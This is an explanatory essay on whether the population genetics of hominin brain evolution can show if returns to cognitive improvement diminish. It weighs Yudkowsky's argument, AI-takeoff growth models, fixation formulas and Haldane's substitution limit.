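# What population genetics can and cannot tell us about returns to cognitive improvement

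## What would it mean for cognitive improvement to have diminishing returns?

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve once AI systems do most AI research. Much of the disagreement is about whether each gain in ability makes the next one easier or harder to get. Some forecasters look to biology for an answer. The human brain reached its present abilities within a few million years, and population genetics, the mathematics of how genetic variants spread, limits how this could have happened.

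The idea that machines might improve machines goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would therefore design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Companies already give part of this work to AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) lists systems that have found better training methods, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

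Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and they can find each one only once. This works against the intelligence explosion that Good thought "unquestionable". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers have already made those gains, and further ones take more work.

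*AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters define its start and end differently, so the same course of AI progress can have different takeoff lengths under different definitions. In Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, takeoff runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it runs from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

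We can't yet tell from data on AI progress how fast takeoff would be. Tadepalli ran many simulations of AI research, drawing the inputs from recent trends and keeping the numbers of chips and human researchers constant. Progress entered self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the runs. Because this direct evidence is inconclusive, indirect evidence is useful.

### Why forecasters look to human evolution

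Human evolution is the only completed case of a process that started without human-level intelligence and produced it. Forecasters have used it in two ways. The older use concerns whether human-level AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace it to writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared evolved minds to birds, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anybody built an aeroplane. The other use concerns the pace of improvement. If brains kept improving at a steady or rising rate as they approached the human level, then perhaps improvement does not become steeply harder there. Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest statement of this second argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

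### Three kinds of return

A return is the output per unit of input. In discussions of intelligence, people use "return" for three different quantities, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The *cognitive return* is the gain in cognitive ability from one more unit of improvement effort. The unit might be a favourable mutation in evolution, or a year of a researcher's time in AI research. Cognitive returns diminish when each unit adds less ability than the one before.

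The *fitness return on cognition* is the gain in reproductive success from one more unit of cognitive ability. In biology, fitness is about leaving descendants, and only indirectly about health or strength. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century, had one child. Greater ability also has drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom mention that a better brain may consume more energy and require a longer childhood, and add that where most animals die young, a talent for learning has little time to be useful.

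Yudkowsky uses household lighting to illustrate what happens when greater cognitive ability stops improving fitness. A household whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when light bulbs become more efficient. Similarly, a species that already outwits its prey may evolve a smaller brain when its brain design becomes more efficient. Its ability would then stop rising, even if further ability took few resources to build.

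The *return on reinvestment* is the further improvement that comes from using one unit of ability to make more improvements. AI research has this feedback loop because a better system can do better research on its successor. Biological evolution largely lacks it because a cleverer ancestor did not produce better mutations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the tipping point for AI in terms of this return. Progress becomes self-sustaining once a gain in research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of the research.

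### A numerical example

Suppose we can measure ability in points and divide improvement effort into equal units. The table shows how many points each unit adds.

| Returns | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Fourth unit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Diminishing | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| Increasing | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 | 81.25 |

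Here the effort comes from outside, at a steady rate. With reinvestment, the effort grows along with the ability. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. After enough papers, the system needs half as much computing power to run, so the same computers can run two copies, which together write two papers a month, and so on. The first doubling always takes two papers, but the number needed for later doublings varies.

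| Papers needed for each doubling | Copies at work | Months for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

In every row, the next doubling takes more papers than the last. This is true even in the row where progress speeds up, because the workforce there grows faster than the difficulty does. So evidence that improvements become harder to find does not by itself rule out a fast takeoff. We would also need to know how much harder they become.

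The table also shows that whether returns diminish depends on the unit of measurement. In the middle row, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, so returns diminish when measured in doublings. But two papers add one copy, four add two and eight add four, so returns are constant at half a copy per paper when measured in copies. We can choose one scale for copies of a program and use it consistently, but this is harder for intelligence. IQ tests rank people against other people and provide no unit for scoring a chimpanzee, a person and an AI system on the same scale. Tadepalli has the same problem in modelling AI, where the level of technology "has no natural units", and avoids it by working with ratios.

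Economists usually write the model with two numbers. The first, λ, measures how far extra research labour raises the rate of progress, allowing for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If A stands for the efficiency of the AI systems, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then in Ord's version

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

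where k is a constant. If λ equals β, the exponent is 1 and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is larger, growth is faster than exponential, and on paper A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anybody working on such models expects this to happen literally; some limit would intervene first. Ord also shows that growth of this last kind requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. That is a separate condition, for as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, a bigger gain in one generation of systems does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

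The ratio λ/β, which Eth and Davidson call r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the tipping point is r = 1. Estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* put r at about 0.83 for a leading chess program, with a standard error of 0.15, and at roughly 0.3 or less for the American economy as a whole. Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and efficiency (the research that AI gets out of each unit of computing), and requires both to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52.

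### The genetic vocabulary

A person's *genome* is their full set of DNA, about three billion chemical letters carried in two copies, one from each parent. Human genomes are more than 99% identical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry. Where they differ, geneticists call each alternative form a *variant*. For example, most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy, but many people of northern European descent keep it because of a variant that differs by one letter near the gene for the relevant enzyme. A *mutation* is the change, often a copying error, that creates a new variant. The milk-sugar variant began as a mutation in one person in prehistory.

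The *selection coefficient* (s) is the proportional reproductive advantage that one copy of a variant gives its carrier. If carriers raise 103 children on average for every 100 that other people raise, then s is 0.03. Nobody would notice this advantage in a single family, because the number of children depends on so much else. It matters only because it recurs in thousands of families over many generations.

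Variants also become more or less common by chance, which is called *genetic drift*. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a stretch of DNA at random, and some people have more children than others through luck alone. If a variant doesn't affect survival and accounts for half of the copies in a population of ten people, who carry twenty copies between them, luck will typically move that share by about eleven percentage points in one generation. Among ten thousand people, it will move it by about a third of a point. Drift can also eliminate a useful variant, especially a new mutation, which begins as a single copy in one person who may die childless or happen to pass on the other copy.

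Populations usually drift more than you would expect from their headcount. Suppose a farmer has 1,000 cows and 10 bulls. Every calf gets half its DNA from one of the ten bulls, so the herd drifts about as much as an idealised herd of 40 animals, half of them male, that mate at random. Geneticists say the herd has an *effective population size*, or Ne, of about 40, and this number determines the strength of drift.

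A variant reaches *fixation* when it has replaced all the alternatives in a population. Biologists have formulas for the chance that a new mutation reaches fixation and for the time it takes, and both formulas use the selection coefficient. A *hard sweep* occurs when selection carries a new mutation from a single copy to fixation.

However, selection can act without a new mutation. A breeder who wants larger dogs mates the largest ones in the kennel, and the next litters are larger because the dogs already carried variants that affect size. A population's *standing variation* consists of the variants already present when selection begins to favour them.

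*Heritability* is probably the term that misleads people most. It is a ratio of two variances, variance being a measure of how widely individuals differ:

heritability = additive genetic variance ÷ total variance of the trait

*Additive genetic variance* is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of people's variants, and it is the part that selection acts on. One way to estimate heritability is to compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's worked example, the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.8. The method assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.

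A heritability of 0.8 for height means that genetic differences account for about four-fifths of the variation in height among the members of one population in the conditions they live in, not that genes supply four-fifths of any person's height. It does not limit how much height could increase under better conditions. Average heights rose in many countries as food and medicine improved, even though height was highly heritable throughout. Heritability also does not measure how firmly genes specify a trait. The usual example, which appears in both *Who knows heritability and what do they know* and Discover's *Come the reductionist revolution*, is the number of fingers on a hand. Genes specify it, but almost everyone has the same number, so there is almost no variation for heritability to describe.

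Strong selection can bring a trait to that state. Discover explains that when a trait matters a great deal to reproduction, the favourable variants tend to become fixed, which uses up the trait's genetic variation. If a trait still varies genetically, selection on it has been weak, recent or in different directions, or mutation keeps supplying new variants.

Height is a *polygenic trait*, which means that a very large number of genetic variants influence it, each with a small effect. Other traits, such as ABO blood group, depend mainly on a single gene. A person's genetic tendency to be tall or short is like the number of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Most people come out near the middle and very few at the extremes, which is why heights form a bell curve. Tall people usually have a somewhat larger share than average of the common variants that increase height, rather than one variant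 with a large effect.

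## How does the argument from hominin evolution run?

The argument has its background in a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, they debated whether AI systems could improve their own abilities very quickly. The book that collects those posts also contains the 2013 report, in which Yudkowsky argues against the "intelligence fizzle", among other views. On this view, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more effort. If the first gain takes one unit of work, the second might take ten and the third a hundred. A machine that used its gains to improve itself further would soon be improving very slowly.

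Human evolution looks like a counterexample. If intelligence became harder to improve at anything like this rate, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, and they did not. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Later gains in hominin cognition did not take longer than earlier gains of similar size.
2. Hominin brains grew even as they became more efficient, so extra cognition was still improving reproductive success.
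3. A mutation with a very small reproductive advantage almost never reaches fixation, so the mutations that built the human brain must have had appreciable advantages.
4. One species is far ahead of all others in cognition, whereas other species would have nearly caught up if each gain had been much harder than the last.
5. The mutations did not get large reproductive advantages from tiny gains in cognition.

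The conclusion is that the cognitive return on each further favourable mutation did not diminish strongly on the way to human intelligence.

Yudkowsky argues directly for the first four premises. The fifth comes up only in reply to an objection, but the argument depends on it. Natural selection acts on reproductive success, so the premise about weak mutations concerns fitness alone. Timing and the lack of rivals are evidence about cognition. Brain growth is evidence about both fitness and cognition, because selection favours a bigger brain only if the extra tissue produces more ability and the ability produces more descendants. The fifth premise connects fitness to cognition, and without it each mutation could have spread quickly while making its carriers hardly any cleverer.

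Whether intelligence has an upper limit is a separate question, since returns could diminish far below a limit or hold steady until very close to it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this question in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, lists a "practical ceiling" on intelligence among the questions the chapter covers.

### The timing of the gains

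*Australopithecus* was a group of early hominins that walked upright but had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. The later *Homo erectus* had a larger brain. In Yudkowsky's round figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If the later step had needed ten times as much evolution as the earlier one, it would have taken 32 million years at a constant rate.

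Time is a fair measure of effort only if evolution worked in much the same way throughout. Yudkowsky thinks it did, because no change as fundamental as the origin of sexual reproduction occurred while mammals were evolving.

The argument also requires the two steps to be of similar size. We can't infer that from the names of fossil species, because nobody chose these species to mark equal gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky raises this objection and answers that tools, campfires, the throat shapes that matter for speech, and a graph of brain size over time all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating improvement. He admits that this answer involves some hand-waving.

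Intelligence has no unit, which is a difficulty here too, as a reader complained in the online discussion of the report in 2013. We can measure brain volume in cubic centimetres, but we can't convert those into amounts of cognition.

Timing could also mislead us because of a selection effect. Anyone who studies the evolution of intelligence lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however improbable that was. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, but a few lucky people open all five in time. On average, those people will have spent as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, so we can't tell from their times which locks were harder.

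Yudkowsky infers that very improbable steps in evolution should be spread roughly evenly over the Earth's history, and that the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to plausibly contain one. A reader disagreed in 2013, arguing that intelligence should appear soon after the last improbable step, whenever that happens. If so, that step could be fairly recent.

### Why brains grew instead of shrinking

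Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from better "algorithms", or ways of processing information. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human mind, the process would probably have taken much less time.

The argument about brain size depends on how the body divides its energy. The brain uses roughly 20% of that energy, which the body could otherwise use for, say, the immune system. If a little more energy would increase reproduction more in the immune system than in the brain, individuals who divert it there will leave more descendants. This shift continues until another unit of energy has about the same reproductive value in either place.

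Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. A species that already thinks well enough would resemble the household with bright enough rooms, and would evolve a smaller brain. But another household might light only two rooms because lighting costs £10 a month for each. If new bulbs halve the cost, it might light six rooms, and its bill would rise from £20 to £30. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Greater efficiency can increase total spending on something. Hominin brains became more efficient and grew, so hominins resembled the household that had lit only two rooms.

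Brains could also have shrunk because extra brain tissue produced little extra thinking, even if more thinking would have been useful. Yudkowsky compares this to making meals that each consist of a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. A machine that made buns without any labour would save 9 units, but the tenth hot dog would take 10, so 54 units would still make only nine meals. Similarly, if one part of the brain takes a lot of resources to scale up, saving resources in another part won't add much thinking.

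Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that neither problem was severe. In his view, more brain tissue kept improving cognition, and more cognition kept improving fitness.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that we can't infer from this how large either return was. But the fourfold increase in brain size does rule out one pessimistic view of AI, that every step up in intelligence requires many times more hardware, because getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times as large.

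However, brains have not kept growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky accepts that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history. Improvements in efficiency may even have begun to reduce the resources that brains need overall. This would mean that either the fitness return on cognition or the cognitive return on brain size had levelled off, not that people were becoming less intelligent.

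One participant in the 2013 discussion called this reasoning circular. We have no separate measurement of fitness, so Yudkowsky must infer the fitness return from brain size, which that return is supposed to explain. The participant also pointed out that brains had stopped growing at least 100,000 years ago, and argued that the most important developments in the human brain came while it was not growing.

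The charge of circularity is partly right, because nobody can count how many descendants larger-brained hominins left. But the inference also depends on a general principle, that selection moves energy to wherever it does most for reproduction, and biologists can test this principle on other organs and other species. If it holds, we can learn something about returns from changes in brain size. The point about timing is harder to answer, because it suggests that the brain could improve a great deal without changing in size.

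Another possible explanation for why brain growth stopped is that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so larger brains could have been too dangerous even if useful. Yudkowsky doubts that we are right at this limit, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Another reader replied that we should expect this at the limit. Head size depends partly on chance, so selection would keep the average safely below the size at which most mothers die, and deaths in childbirth would be uncommon but not unknown. If so, we can learn very little about the value of intelligence from the end of brain growth.

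### Weak mutations and stronger selection

The premise about fixation comes from two standard formulas. A new mutation with selection coefficient s has a probability of about 2s of reaching fixation, and in a population of N individuals it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of fixation and takes 875 generations. With an advantage a thousand times smaller, the chance falls to 6 in 100,000 and the time rises to 875,000 generations, more than the few hundred thousand that separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns on single mutations are "lower-bounded by the logic of natural selection".

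An online commenter in a separate discussion looked at the genetics of living people and took the opposite view. Genetic surveys seemed to be finding hundreds or thousands of variants, each weakly linked to a small increase in IQ, which looked to the commenter like diminishing returns.

The lower bound matters most for Yudkowsky's largest concession, that selection on brains almost certainly intensified during hominin evolution. Competition between humans is much more likely to depend on who has the better brain than a fight between scorpions, which may depend on armour. As hominins did more with their brains, more of the competition between them would have depended on cognition.

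This is a problem for the argument from timing. Suppose that selection on cognition was ten times as strong after *Homo erectus* as before. The last 1.8 million years would then contain as much selection as 18 million years at the old rate, which is more than five times the amount in the preceding 3.2 million years. If the gains in the two periods were equal, each unit of selection produced a much smaller gain in the later period.

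Yudkowsky replies that the gains were not equal. Brain size seems to have increased faster in the later period, and stronger selection could explain the acceleration even if the return on each unit of selection stayed constant. The lower bound then limits how far returns could have fallen. If the return on each mutation had diminished strongly, the mutations would have spread too slowly or not at all, however much selection on brains there was in general. So anyone who believes selection was intense should also expect a very large cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees.

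Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex but few new structures. Yudkowsky argues that this is compatible with intense selection, because some mutations can spread only after others have. If mutation B is useful only to individuals who already have mutation A, selection can't do much for B until A is common. A third mutation, C, may need both. Stronger selection can make each mutation spread faster, and it can act on many unrelated mutations at once, but a mutation that depends on earlier ones still can't spread much until those are common. A complicated new organ would need a long sequence of such mutations, and hominins may not have had enough generations for one.

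Yudkowsky also considers a 2007 claim by Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change sped up about a hundredfold after agriculture began. Much of this change may have been adaptation to milk and wheat or changes in skin colour, so it is unclear how much of it affected the brain.

### When small gains have large rewards

All of this concerns how many descendants a mutation's carriers left. To draw conclusions about cognition, Yudkowsky has to rule out mutations that made people only slightly cleverer but much more successful at reproducing. Sexual selection could favor such mutations, because if everybody wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals greatly increases reproductive success. An AI system working on a scientific problem gets no comparable advantage from being slightly better. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that the more sexual selection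 acted on hominin brains, the lower our estimate should be of the cognitive gains that would carry over to machines.

Culture may have had a similar effect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* includes a simple calculation about skills people learn by copying one another. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten people on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A modest improvement in learning therefore doubles how long a skill lasts, and useful skills can accumulate much faster. The post uses this to argue that AI capabilities might increase quickly. But the calculation also shows how a small cognitive gain could have had a large effect on survival and reproduction, which would weaken the link between fitness and cognition.

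### The missing rivals

The remaining evidence comes from other species. Yudkowsky argues that if full grammar had been much harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage without it, chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while hominins were slowly evolving grammar, but they didn't. If returns diminished, we might expect to see the same pattern as with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of its nearest competitor. Yudkowsky allows that evolution doesn't always produce the same result twice, even in very similar species, so the absence of a rival is only probabilistic evidence.

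It is also unclear how much of our lead comes from better brains. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so knowledge accumulates across many people and generations. Yudkowsky grants that the return on better brain algorithms may therefore be smaller than the Moon landing would suggest.

A May 2013 blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accuses Yudkowsky of ignoring cultural evolution. It criticizes a passage on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, in which he treats the human engineers as a constant. The post objects that the engineers' education, software and machines were improving at the same time. The same problem affects tools and campfires as evidence about hominin brains, because hominins could learn to make them from one another and improve them without genetic change.

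## How fast can natural selection fix a new mutation?

A mutation's chance of fixation declines gradually as its advantage shrinks, rather than collapsing below some minimum, so the two formulas behind Yudkowsky's lower bound don't set a firm limit. How weak a mutation can be and still spread depends on the size of the population.

### Why most useful mutations disappear

In a population of constant size, an ordinary copy of a gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average, and a copy with advantage s leaves 1 + s. The number varies by chance. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent rare events, an ordinary copy has a 37% chance of leaving no copies, and a copy with a 3% advantage has a 36% chance. A useful mutation is therefore almost as likely to be lost in its first generation as one with no advantage.

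The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the long-run chance in 1927. Let P be the probability that the mutation never dies out. It dies out only if the descendants of every copy in the next generation die out, which gives

1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

When s is small, P is small too, and the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by P leaves −1 = −(1 + s) + P/2, so P is about 2s.

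A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of fixation. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the population, because the mutation is likely to be lost only while it is rare. Once there are fifty copies, the mutation disappears only if all fifty lines of descent die out. Each has a 94% chance of dying out, so the chance that all fifty do is 0.94^50, or about 5%.

A lost mutation can occur again, but that may take many generations. Read the Sequences' *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay that uses the same two formulas, says that a particular one-letter mutation occurs about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. With a 6% chance of success each time, the mutation would have to occur about 17 times on average, over 1,700 generations, before a successful copy appeared. The essay also calls 3% a large advantage for a single mutation.

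The figure of 2s applies when one copy of the mutation is enough to give the advantage. Some mutations help only people who inherit them from both parents, and selection has little effect on these until they have become fairly common by chance. A mutation that gives such people a 3% advantage has only a 0.14% chance of fixation in a population of 10,000, by the formula for this case in Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962).

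Mutations that improve communication may have a similar problem, since being able to talk is of little use if nobody else can. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) found that a mutation is far less likely to become fixed when its advantage rises with the number of people who have it, even if that advantage eventually becomes very large.

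### Why fixation takes hundreds of generations

Let p be the mutation's share of all the copies of a gene. Once it is common enough for luck to average out, its share changes each generation by

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p)

The mutation spreads slowly at first because there are few copies to multiply, and slowly at the end because there are few competitors left to replace. Kimura and Crow's *Natural Selection and Gene Substitution* (1969) shows that equations of this form describe the process reasonably well whether the population is growing, shrinking or constant.

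The time is easiest to calculate from the odds, p/(1 − p), which is the ratio of favourable to alternative copies. Under this equation the odds grow exponentially at rate s. They start at about 1/N, with one favourable copy among N, and end at about N, with one alternative copy left. This N²-fold increase takes ln(N²)/s generations, or 2 ln(N)/s.

In Yudkowsky's example, the mutation's fitness advantage (s) is 0.03 and the population size (N) is 500,000. Fixation therefore takes 2 ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. The mutation spends about 284 of those generations below a 1% share, 306 between 1% and 99%, and 284 rising from 99% to fixation.

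Population size makes little difference. In a population of 100,000, the same mutation takes 768 generations, only 107 fewer, but halving the advantage, s, doubles the time to 1,750. The formula is more sensitive to s because s lies outside the logarithm, as Roberts and Josephs (2026) note in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*.

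The result is only a rough average. *How Long Does It Take to Fix a Favorable Mutation* (2020) points out that equations that leave out chance are inaccurate when a mutation is very rare or nearly universal. For instance, the mutations that survive are mostly those that had good luck early on, which shortens the start of Yudkowsky's example by roughly 90 generations. The article also notes that actual times can vary a good deal around the average, even in very large populations.

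### Drift has no sharp cut-off

Neither formula works for very weak mutations. If s is zero, 2s gives no chance of fixation at all, yet mutations with no effect reach fixation all the time through drift. Kimura's more general formula covers both cases. It treats the mutation's share as a quantity that selection pushes steadily upwards while drift jostles it at random. When the effective population size is equal to the actual size N, the chance that a single new copy reaches fixation is

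U = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

In a large population with a clearly useful mutation, the denominator is almost 1 and the formula reduces to about 2s. As s approaches zero, the result approaches 1/(2N), because without selection each of the population's 2N copies of the gene has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later copies.

The table applies the formula to a population of 10,000.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
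|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 (harmful) | 0.000004 | 0.07 times |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.00005 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 1.2 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 4 times |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 40 times |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 1,200 times |

Even a mutation with a 3% advantage, as in Yudkowsky's example, fails to reach fixation 94% of the time. He is right that a mutation whose advantage is too small is "very likely not to spread at all", but evolution depends on whether helpful mutations reach fixation much more often than harmful ones. With an advantage of 0.00001, an equally harmful mutation reaches fixation two-thirds as often as a helpful one, so selection could not build anything complicated out of such mutations. With an advantage of 0.0001, helpful mutations reach fixation about 55 times as often as equally harmful ones, so selection still works even though the advantage is 300 times smaller than in Yudkowsky's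 example.

Population size also limits how long fixation can take. Yudkowsky's formula gives 875,000 generations for an advantage of 0.00003 in a population of 500,000. But de Boer and colleagues put the effective size of early human populations at no more than 10,000 to 15,000. In a population of 10,000, drift largely determines what happens to a mutation with such a small advantage. If the mutation reaches fixation at all, it does so within about 4N generations, which is 40,000 generations or a million years.

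The supply of mutations matters as well. McCandlish and Stoltzfus's *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* describes many models of evolution that multiply the rate at which mutations arise by their chance of fixation. Suppose changing any one of 100 DNA letters would give a 1% advantage, and each letter mutates once every 100 million times it is copied. A population of 10,000 would then fix about 80 such mutations in 200,000 generations. It would also fix about 80 if 10,000 letters each offered a 0.01% advantage.

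However, those 80 weaker mutations would together add only a hundredth as much fitness, because fewer weak mutations succeed and each adds less. If the supply of mutations stays the same and their typical advantage falls to a tenth, fitness rises only a hundredth as fast. This supports Yudkowsky's general point. Sharply falling fitness returns would have slowed evolution a great deal unless many more useful mutations became available.

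Nobody knows how many useful mutations were available to hominins. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, assumes that one new mutation in a million is beneficial, a figure from experiments on bacteria. On that assumption, about 100 beneficial mutations would have reached fixation in 500,000 generations if their average advantage was 0.01%, and about 9,900 if it was 1%.

### Haldane's limit on the total

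Many mutations can spread through a population at the same time, so we can't calculate how many could have spread during human evolution from the time one takes. In 1957 Haldane proposed a limit on that number. For a mutation to spread, people without it must die more often or have fewer children than people with it. Haldane called these extra deaths and missing births "selective deaths".

In a population of N where a share p carries the mutation, selection causes about s(1 − p)N selective deaths in a generation. Meanwhile, p rises by sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second shows that each small rise in p costs N/p deaths per unit of increase. Adding these up from the starting share p₀ until fixation gives a total of

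N × ln(1/p₀)

The advantage s cancels out because a more useful mutation causes more selective deaths per generation but takes fewer generations to spread. If one copy in 10,000 carries the mutation at the start, total selective deaths are 9.2 times the population for organisms with one copy of each gene, and 18.4 times for organisms like us with two, if each copy gives half the benefit. Haldane took 30 times the population as a typical figure, since some mutations require more deaths.

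Haldane then assumed that selective deaths could be about 10% of the population per generation. That allows one substitution, the complete replacement of one variant by another, every 300 generations. If our lineage separated from that of chimpanzees 6.5 million years ago and generations lasted 25 years, it has had 260,000 generations. That is enough for about 870 substitutions, including those affecting the gut, the skin and the immune system as well as the brain.

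The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 30 million letters, according to Nelson, so this limit was an obvious puzzle. Kimura proposed in 1968 that most substitutions are neutral, so drift alone can fix them, without selective deaths, at a rate equal to the mutation rate. His explanation did not settle whether 870 is the right ceiling for useful substitutions.

One objection is that the limit comes from comparing the average person with someone who probably never existed. Suppose 10,000 mutations are spreading, each with a 1% advantage, and the average person lacks 1,000 of them. Nelson calculates that someone with all 10,000 would have to leave over 23,000 children for every one left by the average person. But nobody has all 10,000. The mathematician Warren Ewens instead compared the average person with the fittest person likely to be alive, which relaxes the limit to about one substitution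 every 20 generations for mutations with a 1% advantage. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) accept this correction in *Substitution load revisited*.

In the late 1960s John Sved, Jack King and John Maynard Smith also objected that Haldane had treated the deaths needed to fix each mutation as separate. If the individuals with the fewest favourable variants are the ones that die, a single death removes many unfavourable variants. Maynard Smith modelled this as *truncation selection*, in which the less fit half of the population dies in every generation. But Matheson and colleagues point out that his model also assumes that the surviving half always produces enough young to refill the population, so it is unclear how much of the faster selection in his model comes from the pattern of deaths and how much from the assumption about births.

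Selection may also act through deaths that would have happened anyway. Imagine a valley with food for 100 adults where 300 children are born in each generation. Two hundred will die young however well adapted they all are, so selection affects only which ones die. Biologists call this *soft selection*. Under *hard selection*, a poorly adapted individual dies regardless of how many competitors it has. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* makes this argument.

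Soft selection weakens Haldane's limit but can't remove it, because parents can have only so many children. In 1971 Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately worked out how fast substitutions could occur if k offspring per adult remain after deaths unrelated to genes. In a species with one copy of each gene, the minimum gap between substitutions is ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations, where p₀ is the mutation's starting frequency. The gap is 97 generations when k is 1.1, which is close to Haldane's 10%, and about 23 when k is 1.5. Our 260,000 generations would then allow about 2,700 or 11,400 substitutions, or roughly half as many if carrying two copies of each gene doubles the gap.

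Felsenstein also argued that a useful mutation imposes no cost if the environment stays the same. The cost arises when the population has to adapt to a changed environment, and a population that can't bear it dies out rather than evolving more slowly.

There is little evidence on how many deaths are selective in nature. Matheson and colleagues used an experiment on 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, in eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Selective deaths ranged from 8.5% to 95% of all deaths. But a plant scatters far more seeds than a woman can have children, and the experiment did not reproduce natural conditions. They conclude that there is no general formula for the speed limit, because it depends on when in life selection and crowding act. For humans, 870 is therefore one of several estimates, not a maximum.

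### Limits measured in bits

Robert Worden proposed a different limit in 1995. He measured evolution in *bits*, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes everyone blue-eyed, the species has gained one bit. Worden argued that this information comes from which offspring survive. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which is worth three bits. If each pair has n offspring, the limit is log₂(n/2) bits per generation for all parts of the body combined.

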